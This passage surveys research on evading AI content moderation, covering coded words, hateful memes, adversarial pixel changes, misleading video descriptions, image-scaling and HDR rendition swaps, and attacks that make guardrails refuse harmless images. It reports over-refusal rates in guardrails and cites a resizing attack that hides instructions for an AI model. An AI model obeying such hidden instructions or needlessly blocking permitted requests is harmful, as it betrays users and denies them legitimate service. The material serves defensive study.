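The researchers also had people check whether the models understood the codes. GPT-4o-mini misinterpreted 60 percent of the initials when given examples in the prompt and 63 percent after fine-tuning. Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably only about 30 sentences, but the gap between catching over 90 percent and misunderstanding more than half is large. Like the model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on SmuggleBench, GPT-4o-mini had apparently learned to recognise a suspicious style.

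More training data doesn't necessarily solve this. Jian and colleagues tested three small models before and after fine-tuning them on real moderation data from platforms. The evasion rate fell from 92.2 to 89.1 percent for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

### Does the model know the code?

A model may fail to flag a coded post because it never learned the code, or because it learned the code but doesn't apply it. A glossary fixes the first problem. A better instruction might be enough to fix the second.

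Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, what the terms in their glossary mean. They varied whether the prompt defined "dog whistle" and whether it hinted that the term "secretly" means something.

| Prompt | Answers with the hidden meaning (%) |
|---|---|
| No definition, no hint | 8.5 |
| Hint only | 29.6 |
| Definition only | 43.7 |
| Definition and hint | 54.3 |

Neither the hint nor the definition reveals what any term means, so most of the increase must come from information that GPT-3 had already learned but didn't produce without them. It gave the hidden meaning of 80 percent of the dog whistles under at least one of 12 prompts, and it probably hadn't learned the meanings of the other 20 percent. Only 29 percent of its answers were correct for internet slang, which changes fastest, compared with 56 percent for terms from formal politics.

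But this test included only dog whistles, so the same question would need to be tested on innocent words before a moderation system used it on every post.

The Chinese results also suggest that models don't always use what they have learned. In the test by Yang, Cui and colleagues, GPT-4o caught 49 percent of the toxic sentences with homophones when given instructions in Chinese, but only 21 percent of the same sentences when given instructions in English. Its results on plain sentences differed by only 4 points. Changing the language of the instructions adds no information about homophones. The Chinese instructions may have made GPT-4o flag odd sentences more often in general, but more likely they prompted it to use what it had learned about Chinese pronunciation.

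Telling a model to reason doesn't reliably have this effect. One of the RedNote comments reads "This building is sheltered from the wind", which in Chinese sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o considered offensive homophones in its written reasoning but reported finding none. Over the whole set, chain-of-thought prompting increased GPT-4o's misses from 141 to 157.

Fillies and colleagues disguised more and more of the important words in 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, using seven kinds of disguise. In separate tests, they asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, what the sentences meant and whether to flag them. Sound-alike spellings such as "Kovit" had little effect, and five of the models still flagged most sentences when about half of each was altered, the highest level tested. Code words, which are ordinary words given a new meaning,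 were the most effective disguise.

About one code word was enough to bring the models' success at recovering the original wording below half, but it took 1.7 to 3.7 code words, depending on the model, before they let half of the sentences through. (The paper gives both 2.7 and 3.7 for GPT-4o-mini.) The models were therefore flagging sentences they couldn't fully decode, presumably because the remaining words still sounded like misinformation.

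This is weak evidence that the models misunderstood something people would have understood. No human readers took part, and a code word a researcher has just chosen has no established meaning. The paper also gives no item-by-item counts like those in CamHarmTI, which would directly measure knowledge the models had but didn't use.

A model can also identify a coded message correctly but explain it wrongly. When Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 a message containing "did you see Kyle?", it labelled the message as covert white supremacy, but its explanation missed the pun on "Sieg Heil" and gave a false connection instead. A moderator would have removed the right post, but anyone using the explanation to update a glossary would have added an error.

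None of these tests put the coded words inside a picture. If they had, an OCR program could lose an emoji it can't convert, and the system could then take the remaining words literally. Even a perfect transcription might not be enough, since Saha, Suresh and colleagues (*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, 2026) found that models often describe a picture and its text correctly but don't combine them into the harmful meaning.

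## Memes and short videos whose meaning lies in the combination

The caption "Look how many people love you" is kind over a photograph of a crowd but cruel over one of a tumbleweed in an empty desert. Neither the caption nor the desert photograph breaks any rule by itself. A hateful meme can work the same way, combining a harmless picture with a harmless sentence to insult an ethnic or religious group, so the person who posts it doesn't need to disguise a word or hide a symbol.

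### Two captions and two pictures

Changing one word of the caption gives four possible memes:

| | Tumbleweed in a desert | Crowd of people |
|---|---|---|
| "Look how many people love you" | Cruel | Kind |
| "Look how many people hate you" | Kind | Cruel |

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) uses three of these pairings to illustrate the problem. With all four, simple arithmetic shows why scoring each part alone must fail.

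Suppose a system gives each caption and each picture its own score, adds the two, and flags a meme if the total exceeds a threshold T. To flag both cruel memes, it needs

love + desert > T and hate + crowd > T, so all four scores together exceed 2T.

To pass both kind ones, it needs

love + crowd ≤ T and hate + desert ≤ T, so all four scores together are at most 2T.

These can't both be true, so the system gets at least one meme wrong, whatever the scores are. Flagging a meme when either part looks bad doesn't help, because each caption and each picture also appears in a kind meme.

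A set with only one cruel pairing is easier to classify. "Love the way you smell today" is mean over a picture of a skunk but nice over roses, while "Skunks have a very particular smell" is harmless over both. If the friendly caption and the skunk get one point each and the threshold is 1.5, adding the scores flags only the cruel pairing. But the skunk also raises the score of any other friendly caption it appears with, such as one about a visitor to somebody's garden.

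If a vision-language model recognises the desert and reads the caption but still labels the cruel meme as kind, the failure is one of interpretation. If OCR passes only the caption to a text classifier, the failure is one of reading, because the picture is lost before classification, as the colours were in the hotel review. The captions in CamHarmTI also depend on their pictures, but a model first has to find a hidden word. The Squidward meme in the Oversight Board's Holocaust denial case was simpler than either, because its speech bubble would have broken the rule even without the cartoon.

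### The Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI built a dataset of 10,000 memes meant to be hard to classify from the image or the text alone. They started from memes in public social media groups in the United States and removed those with slurs, because slurs are hateful without any picture. Annotators then rebuilt memes with licensed stock photographs that kept the original meaning, and other annotators rated how hateful the new memes were.

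For the hateful memes, the annotators looked for harmless counterparts, which the paper calls benign confounders. A counterpart changes the picture or the caption as little as possible while making the meme harmless. The test set has 1,000 memes:

- 400 are hateful only in combination.
- 100 are hateful because of one part alone, nearly always the text.
- 200 are harmless counterparts with a new picture.
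- 200 are harmless counterparts with a new caption.
- 100 are unrelated harmless memes.

The counterparts make it hard to succeed with one part, though not impossible. A model that flagged exactly those captions that occur in hateful memes would be wrong only about the 200 counterparts with new pictures, so it could in principle score 80 percent. The models of 2020 came nowhere near that:

| Input or method | Accuracy on the test set (%) |
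|---|---|
| Picture only, two models | 52.4 to 52.7 |
| Caption only | 62.8 |
| Separate scores for picture and caption, averaged | 63.2 |
| Best model that processes both together | 69.5 |
| People | 84.7 |

Averaging separate scores improved on the caption alone by only 0.4 points, which fits the arithmetic above. The models received the caption as typed text, so their errors can't come from failing to read it, although they may have misrecognised what was in the picture.

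Facebook then held a competition with a new test set. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) describes the entry that came third out of 3,173 participants, with an accuracy of 76.5 percent.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The dataset is still in use. This table combines results from two papers. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called RA-HMD, and *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called ProKDA.

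| System | Trained on Hateful Memes? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | No | 71.3 |
| ALARM, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, on the labels alone | 75.6 |
| MemeReason, using Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 81.2 |
| RA-HMD, using Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 82.1 |
| ProKDA, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 83.5 |

ProKDA scores just below the human average of 84.7 percent and within the range of 83 to 87 percent found across different batches of human judgements. But it was trained on thousands of memes that the same annotators had built in the same way as the test memes. Without such training, the same model scored barely higher than the caption-only model of 2020.

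The table has no closed model newer than GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues left such models out because safety filters may block their answers about very harmful memes. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *ExPO-HM*, where the server blocked over 30 percent of their requests to OpenAI's reasoning models. The strongest current models might do much better than GPT-4o, or they might often return no verdict.

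An accuracy of 83.5 percent is also far too low for automatic removal. If ProKDA misclassifies hateful and harmless memes at the same rate, its false positive rate is about 16.5 percent, twice that of the model fine-tuned on SmuggleBench. The rate on real posts would probably be lower, because four fifths of the harmless memes in the test are counterparts designed to be difficult.

### Altering the picture, the caption or both

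All of these scores are for unaltered memes. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, a 2021 paper for a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues from Facebook AI and academia altered memes from the dataset to reverse the verdicts of several classifiers. They slightly changed pixels in the pictures and added emoji, typing errors and unusual characters to the captions.

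They varied how much the attacker knew. The table gives the percentage of memes classified correctly before the change that the classifiers got wrong after it.

| What the attacker has | Picture altered | Caption altered |
|---|---|---|
| No access and no expertise | 5 to 8 | 9 to 15 |
| No access, but technical skill | 12 to 17 | not tested |
| A public component that the classifier uses to process images | 45 | not tested |
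| The dataset that the classifier learned from | 44 | 16 to 19 |
| The whole classifier | up to 98 | 25 to 30 |

(Heavier random changes to the caption also reversed 25 to 30 percent of the verdicts without any access, but they disrupted the text much more.)

These shares include attempts to make harmless memes look hateful, so they aren't evasion rates. They also leave out memes that the classifiers got wrong before any attack, which were 30 to 40 percent of the test set.

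Combining picture and caption gave the classifiers little protection. Although they relied mostly on the caption, an attacker who had the dataset could reverse 44 percent of their correct verdicts by altering only the picture. When such an attacker altered both, the most vulnerable classifier misjudged 73 percent of the memes it had previously classified correctly. In tests by Kiela and colleagues, that classifier was about 62 percent accurate on unaltered memes, so the attack would reduce its accuracy to about 17 percent.

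Altering a meme's picture could fool the classifiers even when the caption was unchanged. How a classifier combined the picture and caption made little difference. The main results don't include the same attacks on classifiers that used only the picture or only the caption, so they don't show whether combining the two made a classifier slightly easier or harder to fool.

These attacks change the information the classifier gets from the image. In one of them, altered pixels make the image component's output for the hateful meme resemble its output for the harmless counterpart. A person still sees the skunk in the hateful meme, but the rest of the classifier receives numbers closer to those for the roses in the harmless one, and its decision may be reasonable given that input. More knowledge of how captions and pictures combine wouldn't help, because those numbers no longer represent a skunk.

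Aggarwal and Mathew (2023), in *HateProof*, report that simple changes by people who knew little about the models lowered macro F1 by as much as 10 percent. Training on altered examples, combined with training that compared related memes, recovered much of the loss for some attacks.

### Short videos with a misleading description

A short video adds moving pictures and sound, and the uploader usually supplies text as well. In *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested whether misleading text could change a model's verdict on a video. They collected 1,009 YouTube Shorts, most 10 to 90 seconds long, and excluded videos about politics and war. Four annotators, who agreed closely on the labels, rated 54.9 percent of the videos inappropriate for attacking or demeaning people or for containing abusive or violent language.

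Each model received five frames from an unaltered video, a transcript and a description of the sound, along with three false interpretations: one of the picture, one of the sound and one of the video as a whole. These interpretations presented inappropriate videos as innocent and appropriate ones as disturbing. The model then explained what the video meant and, in a second step, gave a verdict based on that explanation alone.

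Denying what the video showed often failed because the models flagged the contradiction. Keeping the facts but changing their meaning, for example by calling laughter mockery, worked better. This attack changes only how a model interprets a video, not the frames or the transcript.

| Model | Inappropriate videos passed (%) | Appropriate videos flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.7 | 98.0 |
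| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 86.4 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.1 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.2 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA 7B | 83.4 | 94.7 |
| LLaVA 13B | 93.9 | 94.5 |

The first column is the evasion rate and the second the false positive rate. (The row for LLaVA 13B may contain an error, since the paper gives it an overall error rate lower than both of these figures.)

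The paper reports no results without the misleading text, so the effect of the attack is hard to measure exactly, but it must be large. If a model ignores the videos and guesses, or gives every video the same verdict, its two rates add up to about 100. GPT-4o mini's rates add up to 183, so its answers must have followed the text, which always suggested the wrong verdict.

Mustakim and colleagues emphasise that models differ. Qwen2.5-VL 7B resisted the attack on 41 percent of inappropriate videos but on hardly any appropriate ones, while GPT-4.1 mini did better on the appropriate ones. The two kinds of failure pose different risks for a platform. An uploader could use the attack to keep an abusive video online. To get a harmless video removed, someone else would have to attach misleading text to it, for example in a report, if the platform gives reports to the model.

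Attacking all three parts together mattered less than the paper suggests. GPT-4o mini got 84 percent of its verdicts wrong when only the account of the sound was misleading, and 91 percent under the full attack. Gemma 3 4B did slightly worse when only the account of the picture was misleading than under the full attack. LLaVA 13B was the main exception. Its error rate was at most 49 percent when one part was attacked, but over 93 percent when all three were.

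The three texts together averaged almost 2,000 characters. An uploader could fit that into some description fields, but the attack would work only if the platform passed the description to the model and the model treated it as a reliable account of the video. The study didn't test a prompt that labels the text as the uploader's claim, although its instructions warned the models that internet content can be misleading.

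The error rates are based on the human labels. Mustakim and colleagues used another language model, Mistral 7B, only to judge the explanations given by five of the models. It scored them from 0 to 3 on each of four qualities, such as whether they identified possible harm. The totals ranged from 3.3 to 6.8 out of 12.

The paper concludes that the attack degrades ethical reasoning, but it reports no scores for explanations written without the attack and no check of the judge against human scores. Mistral 7B also rated the explanations as very confident and nearly always consistent with the verdicts. This consistency is unsurprising, since each verdict came from the explanation alone, but it suggests that the mistake was already in the explanation when the model gave its verdict.

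### Training that separates matched memes

The simplest defence for memes is to give the matched pairs more weight in training. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, showed the model these memes more often so that it had to use both the image and the text. Their system came fourth in Facebook's competition, but it also combined several models, so its rank doesn't measure the effect of the extra weight alone.

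A classifier first converts a meme into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two memes with the same caption get similar embeddings even if only one is hateful, which makes them hard to tell apart. A later method, *RGCL* (retrieval-guided contrastive learning), addresses this weakness. For each training example, it finds the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar meme with the opposite label, which is often the example's matched counterpart. Training then moves the example's embedding closer to the first meme's and farther from the second's.

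With p for the similarity to the first and n for the similarity to the second, a simplified version of the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log( eᵖ / (eᵖ + eⁿ) )

If a cruel meme is more similar to its kind counterpart (n = 0.9) than to another cruel meme (p = 0.6), the loss is 0.85. If training changes these values to n = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the loss falls to 0.37.

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, found that their method raised accuracy on Hateful Memes from 76.0 to 78.8 percent. It helped much less with unfamiliar memes. When they trained the classifier on HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19, and tested it on Hateful Memes, the method raised accuracy only from 49.5 to 50.9 percent, which is no better than guessing.

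### Retrieving similar labelled memes

The same embeddings allow another kind of verdict. The system finds the labelled memes most similar to a new one and lets them vote, with more similar memes counting for more:

score = sum of (label × similarity), where the label is +1 for hateful and −1 for harmless.

If the nearest memes are a hateful one with a similarity of 0.9, a harmless one with 0.8 and a hateful one with 0.3, the score is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the system flags the new meme. A platform can add newly labelled memes to the collection without retraining the model. Unlike the near-duplicate filters for image spam, the method doesn't need a copy of the same picture, but it depends on embeddings that separate a hateful meme from its harmless counterpart.

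In the test on unfamiliar memes, voting with labelled examples from Hateful Memes gave an accuracy of 50.3 percent with ordinary embeddings and 59.9 percent after the contrastive training. RA-HMD applies the idea to a vision-language model, with better results. This table shows accuracy, in percent, when the training memes and the test memes came from different datasets:

| Training and test | Added classifier | Model's own answer | Vote of similar labelled memes |
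|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HarMeme, tested on Hateful Memes | 55.4 | 64.3 | 69.3 |
| Trained on Hateful Memes, tested on HarMeme | 52.2 | 60.3 | 81.7 |

When the training and test memes came from the same dataset, the three methods differed by at most 0.3 points. Retrieval had an advantage only with unfamiliar memes. An ordinarily fine-tuned model with four labelled examples in its prompt was less effective, scoring 60.6 percent on Hateful Memes and 62.4 percent on HarMeme.

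"Unfamiliar" here means only that the model had not trained on the new dataset. The labelled memes used in the vote still came from that dataset. For Hateful Memes, they were a training set of about 8,500. A platform facing a new kind of hateful meme would have no such collection until people had recognised and labelled some examples.

Mei and colleagues also report that RA-HMD misses subtle visual details. Neither retrieval nor matched pairs would fix that, because the model would still combine the caption with an incomplete account of the picture.

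*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) instead retrieves descriptions of past misjudgements, such as taking a slogan literally when an absurd picture contradicts it. On memes with random black and white pixels added, the model's accuracy was 7.8 points higher with these descriptions than without them.

### Explaining before the verdict

Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain how the picture and caption fit together before it decides helped before fine-tuning but not after. In the *ExPO-HM* tests, it raised the macro F1 of the model without fine-tuning from 59.8 to 65.9 on Hateful Memes. Xu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 75.6 percent when they trained the model to give only the verdict and 72.0 percent when they trained it to explain first.

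The two teams fixed this in different ways. ExPO-HM first trains the model on a policy manual that lists types of attack and targeted groups. It then trains the model to name these before training it to give plain verdicts, and rewards explanations that lead to confident, correct answers. Its macro F1 reached 81.1, slightly above RA-HMD's 80.2. Human raters gave its explanations an average of 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for explanations from a more standard training method.

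ProKDA first trains a model to explain memes using background information from Wikipedia, then trains it to give only a verdict, and finally trains it on memes it was unsure about. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy from 83.5 to 80.4 percent, so learning the background helped even though the model no longer wrote an explanation before each verdict.

The main results for both systems come from the datasets they were trained on, so they don't show whether the gains extend to unfamiliar kinds of meme. The tests also didn't include misleading context. That matters because the video study also had models explain first and give a verdict second, partly because this order made its attack more effective. Once a model had explained away an abusive video as a joke, it gave a verdict that matched the explanation.

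A platform could instead have the model explain the video before it receives any text from the uploader, then send the video to a reviewer if adding the text changes the verdict. Mustakim and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown how much this check would help or how many honest descriptions would trigger it.

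## Attacks that cause neither failure

A system that fails to read or understand a post has at least received the post that users see, but some attacks send it a different image. Suppose someone on the platform that bans picnics uploads a picture that shows PICNIC AT NOON on every phone, but the copy that reaches the moderation system shows an empty lake. OCR correctly finds no text, and the system correctly labels the lake "safe". The system read its input perfectly, so a better reader wouldn't help, even though missing the harmful words meets the literal definition of a reading failure.

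In other attacks, the system receives the same image as human viewers, but pixel changes too faint for people to notice reverse its verdict. If the result is a false alarm, the post has no harmful content to miss, so neither definition applies.

### When no pixel arrives

The simplest mismatch occurs when a system never receives the picture. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, which are models that screen requests to an AI application before the main model answers. They sent 100 harmful requests as typed text, then as pictures of the same plain words. Two text-only guardrails, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B, blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests, respectively, but none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which also accepts images, blocked 99 in both forms.

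The two text-only guardrails also passed all 200 harmless requests that arrived as pictures. A model that read images poorly would probably catch a few harmful items and wrongly flag a few harmless ones. An evasion rate of 100 percent with a false positive rate of zero suggests that the content never reached the model, which is the case here because both guardrails accept only text.

### How resizing can swap one picture for another

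In an image-scaling attack, resizing turns the picture into a different one before the system receives it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced these attacks and showed that they caused obvious misclassifications in image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services did not disclose how they resized images. Quiring, Klein and colleagues then identified why the attacks work in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020).

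Suppose software shrinks a picture from 2,048 to 256 pixels on a side. The quickest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each 8-by-8 block and discards the other 63. People looking at the full-size picture see mostly the discarded pixels. An attacker can therefore determine the entire image the model receives by controlling only the copied pixels, 1.6 percent of the total.

Other methods compute each new pixel from a small window of old ones. For a square picture, Quiring and colleagues give a limit on the share of pixels that can affect the result:

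share ≤ (window width / scaling ratio)²

At a ratio of 8, a window 2 pixels wide uses at most 6 percent of the picture, and a window 4 pixels wide uses at most 25 percent. The share shrinks as the upload gets larger, and the uploader chooses the size.

Area scaling removes the cause by averaging all the pixels in each block, so its window is always as wide as the scaling ratio. If one pixel in a white block of 64 is black, nearest-neighbour scaling may return black, but the average is still 98 percent of full brightness. To make the average dark, an attacker has to darken most of the block, which people would see.

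### How well the resizing defences worked

Quiring and colleagues tested this on photographs of ordinary objects with the image classifier VGG19, and asked 36 people what they saw in the manipulated full-size pictures. When the attack targeted the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries, whose common scaling methods used windows of fixed width, most participants did not notice the hidden picture once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. When it targeted bilinear and bicubic scaling in the Pillow library, which widens its window as the ratio grows, they always noticed it.

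The researchers then attacked area scaling with methods designed for it. Every attack turned the small copy into the attacker's chosen picture, but also made that picture visible at full size. The attacks typically had to change about half of the pixels and largely overwrote the original.

These tests used a stricter standard of success than a moderation evader needs. Quiring and colleagues counted an attack as failed if people noticed the hidden picture. Someone spreading a banned message may not care if a faint lake shows behind the words, as long as people can read them. The result for area scaling probably still holds, because so little of the original survived. The result for Pillow is less certain, because participants who noticed the hidden picture may have recognised the original too.

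Area scaling can also leave traces of the manipulation that confuse the classifier. As an alternative, the researchers proposed a filter that repairs the picture before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizing method will use with the median of nearby pixels that the method will ignore. The filter stopped every attack in the standard test and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6 percent of cases. On unaltered pictures, the answer stayed the same in about 99 percent of cases. Moderation systems need this repair more than most systems do, because they have to judge the picture that users see as well as avoid the attacker's substitute.

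*Decamouflage* (2020) objects that these defences don't fit existing scaling methods and that the repair degrades the image. The second objection is fairly weak, at least for object recognition, because the median filter reduced accuracy only slightly. Small print might suffer more, but the tests included none. The filter adds little processing time, since it ran almost ten times as fast as VGG19, which is itself a small model by current standards.

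### Detecting a swap

A platform can prevent image-scaling attacks without learning that someone is attempting them. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) therefore describe two ways to detect them. One searches for the regular pattern that altered pixels leave across the picture, and the other compares suspect pixels with their neighbours.

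Both approaches detected 99 to 100 percent of attacks that replaced the whole picture. For attacks that changed only a small area, the search for patterns detected 90 percent and the comparison with neighbours detected at least three quarters. Attackers who knew about the detectors could defeat the search for patterns but not the comparison, so the researchers recommend using both. The results for small areas matter most for moderation, because the harmful part of a post may be one line of text.

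When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the original defences, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that nobody had reported a real attack. Commercial products still had the weakness five years later. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes using resized images to extract user data from systems including Google's Gemini command-line tool. The attack reverses the moderation case, since the user sees a harmless picture and the model receives hidden instructions.

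### What area scaling does not fix

Averaging prevents an attacker from easily replacing the picture, but it still discards detail. Two pixels with brightness 100 and 150 have the same average as two with 125. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ visibly at full size, for example in whether they contain two marks or three, but become bit-for-bit identical after resizing. A model can't tell the two resized images apart with better than 50 percent accuracy, however long it reasons. In the 18 pairs scored on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, each model's output was identical for both images.

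Area scaling also allows such pairs when the ratio is a whole number. The risk is narrow so far. Under bicubic scaling, the method worked only at whole-number ratios, which uploads rarely have by chance. Even after the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to suit the method, only 8 of the resulting pairs had clearly legible marks. They tested marks, not words, and an attacker would need the whole message to disappear.

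*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that models could not read in an image at 512 by 512 pixels but could read after the image was heavily shrunk. The attack succeeded in an average of 59 percent of cases across four closed models. Generic changes to the input gave little protection, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one poorly chosen resizing method.

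The ScaleGuard detector checks whether an image's content stays consistent across sizes. It reduced the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent, and from 42.5 to 15.0 percent when the attacker had one round to adapt to the detector. It rejected none of the matched clean images, but a platform would need to test it on a more varied set, because the content of many ordinary images also changes with size. For example, the text in a photo of a newspaper page becomes unreadable when the photo is shrunk.

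### Two renditions of one photograph

High-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs can cause a moderation system to process a different image from the one people see, even without resizing. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All 15 systems missed the sexual content in all 100 test images because they processed a different rendition from the one shown on an HDR screen. When given the displayed rendition, they detected the content every time.

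A platform could run its moderation model on both renditions, but Shen and colleagues propose comparing the two instead. Their check discounts the brightness differences expected in a genuine HDR photograph, measures how much the renditions still differ in structure and colour at each point, and flags the file if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. Because it uses the largest difference rather than the average, the check can catch a small edit in a large, otherwise unchanged picture.

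The check flagged all 600 attack images, including some in which only an email address or a price differed. It wrongly flagged one of 134 original camera photographs from eight phone models. The researchers also tried to evade the check while keeping different text in the two renditions, and succeeded in 1 of 100 cases.

One error in 134 photographs is too little data to establish the false positive rate, which could plausibly be as high as 4 percent. The photographs also came straight from cameras, so the test doesn't cover edited pictures. But a platform could send flagged files back to the moderation model in the displayed rendition instead of deleting them, and a false alarm would then only use some computing time.

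A platform can also avoid the problem by publishing the exact picture its system judged. Shen and colleagues note that converting uploads to the standard rendition removes the second view, though users lose the HDR effect. The same approach works for resizing if the platform publishes the shrunken copy or limits the size of uploads. For text, the platform can instead render it before moderation so that the system judges what readers see.

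For AI assistants, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the picture that the model receives, according to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*. This protects someone who uploads a stranger's picture to an assistant, but a preview at upload doesn't help on a social platform, where the uploader may be the attacker.

### Pixel changes that set off a false alarm

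An attacker who can't exploit the resizing step can instead target the model that receives the resized image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) distinguishes these two kinds of attack. A scaling attack works against any model that receives the resized image, while small pixel changes usually have to be tailored to one model because they exploit how that model classifies images.

Evtimov and colleagues used such changes to reverse verdicts on memes in both directions. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the data-mining conference KDD, concentrates on false alarms. In its scenario, an attacker such as a competitor slightly alters harmless pictures of landscapes, pets or cars and posts them where others will download them. When someone later uploads one to an AI service with an innocent request, such as removing the background, the guardrail rejects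 it as a violation.

The attacker can't know what the request will say, so Shi and colleagues tested each picture with ten realistic requests that they had not used to prepare it. They started with 100 photographs from each of two datasets and allowed two strengths of alteration. The table gives the percentage of harmless inputs that each guardrail flagged, as a range over the two datasets.

| Guardrail | Weaker alteration | Stronger alteration |
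|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4 to 80.5 | 82.8 to 84.3 |
| LLaVA-Guard v1.2 | 74.0 to 77.5 | 78.7 to 79.2 |
| Qwen-Guard v1.2 | 78.4 to 80.6 | 83.2 to 85.9 |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4 to 72.8 | 75.6 to 77.2 |

An older method reached 60 to 69 percent at the stronger setting, so the weakness doesn't depend on one technique. The attacker could also target a category, such as violent crime or sexual content, and the guardrails assigned it in about four of five cases. That choice could matter a lot to the victim on a platform that suspends accounts for some categories and only hides posts for others.

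The guardrails flagged almost none of the unaltered pictures. Shi and colleagues had kept only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe and had replaced any request that caused a false alarm, so this is not a normal false positive rate. The rate can be much higher even without an attack. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested several guardrails on 428 harmless pairs of image and text in which one part looks dangerous by itself. The best wrongly flagged 42.5 percent, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.3 percent. Someone who wants to cause false alarms might therefore only need to collect harmless material of this kind, without altering any pixels.

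Shi and colleagues also call the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no test with viewers. On a standard measure of perceptual difference, where 0 means identical, the pictures scored 0.21 and 0.31. At those values, some viewers may notice a grainy texture, though they might not care, since they would still see a van or a dog.

### Defences against altered pixels

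Lightly processing the images, which many services do anyway, helped only a little. On Llama Guard 3 Vision with the weaker alteration, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4 to 71.2 percent, blurring to 67.0 and smoothing to 61.4. Averaging neighbouring pixels defeats a scaling attack, which depends on a few isolated pixels, but these alterations spread over the whole picture and much of their effect survives.

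Keeping the guardrail model private is the strongest protection in the results, though Shi and colleagues did not present it as a defence. They assumed an attacker with full access to the guardrail's internal parameters, which anyone can download for these four models. Pictures prepared against one guardrail triggered the others only 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time. A platform with a private model is thus much safer from this attack than one that uses a public model unchanged.

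A platform could also require two different models to agree before it blocks a post. Few altered pictures would then be blocked unless the attacker prepared them against both models. But the rule would also let more harmful posts through. If each model misses 10 percent of them, and their misses are independent, 19 percent would evade blocking. It would be better to use the second model only to decide which flagged posts a person reviews.

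### Who pays for the false alarms

The immediate victim is the user whose request or post the system rejects. That user did nothing wrong and can't find out why the system classified an ordinary photograph as violent. The operator has to handle appeals and loses customers. Zhang and colleagues say excessive blocking makes denial of service possible, since an attacker who can't get a harmful answer out of a system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary requests. Fine-tuning on SmuggleBench also raised false positives, but no attacker chose whose content was blocked.

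Shi and colleagues expect frustrated users to eventually switch safety mechanisms off. Users of a social platform can't do that, but its operator can loosen the moderation threshold.

If a platform receives a million posts a day, 1,500 of them harmful, a detector with an evasion rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 3 percent sends about 31,000 posts a day to reviewers. If 20,000 of the harmless posts contain altered pictures and the detector flags 80 percent of those, the total rises to about 47,000.

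If the operator raises the score required to flag a post, ordinary false positives might halve while the evasion rate rises to 25 percent. The queue then shrinks to about 32,000, provided the altered pictures still score above the new threshold, which is likely if the attacker has optimised them to score as unsafe. The reviewers can cope again, but half of their queue is altered pictures, and 225 more harmful posts get through every day even though the people who wrote them did nothing to disguise them.

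No operator or user took part in the study, so this is a prediction about behaviour. A partial precedent is Meta's automatic closing of reports during the pandemic, which helped keep the Squidward meme online.

### What the classification needs

The two-part classification needs an earlier step to check whether the system receives what users see. As with styled text, an investigator can show a person the model's exact input, in this case after all resizing and conversion. If the person can't find the message either, the problem arose before the model read the input, and the fix is to change the processing or the published picture. If the person can find it, the model failed to read or understand it.

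This test also changes how some earlier cases are classified. Small print that disappears when an image is shrunk belongs to the new stage, as does the hotel review whose red words reached the model without their colour. Most words hidden in generated scenes don't belong there, because a person can still read them by squinting at the model's input.

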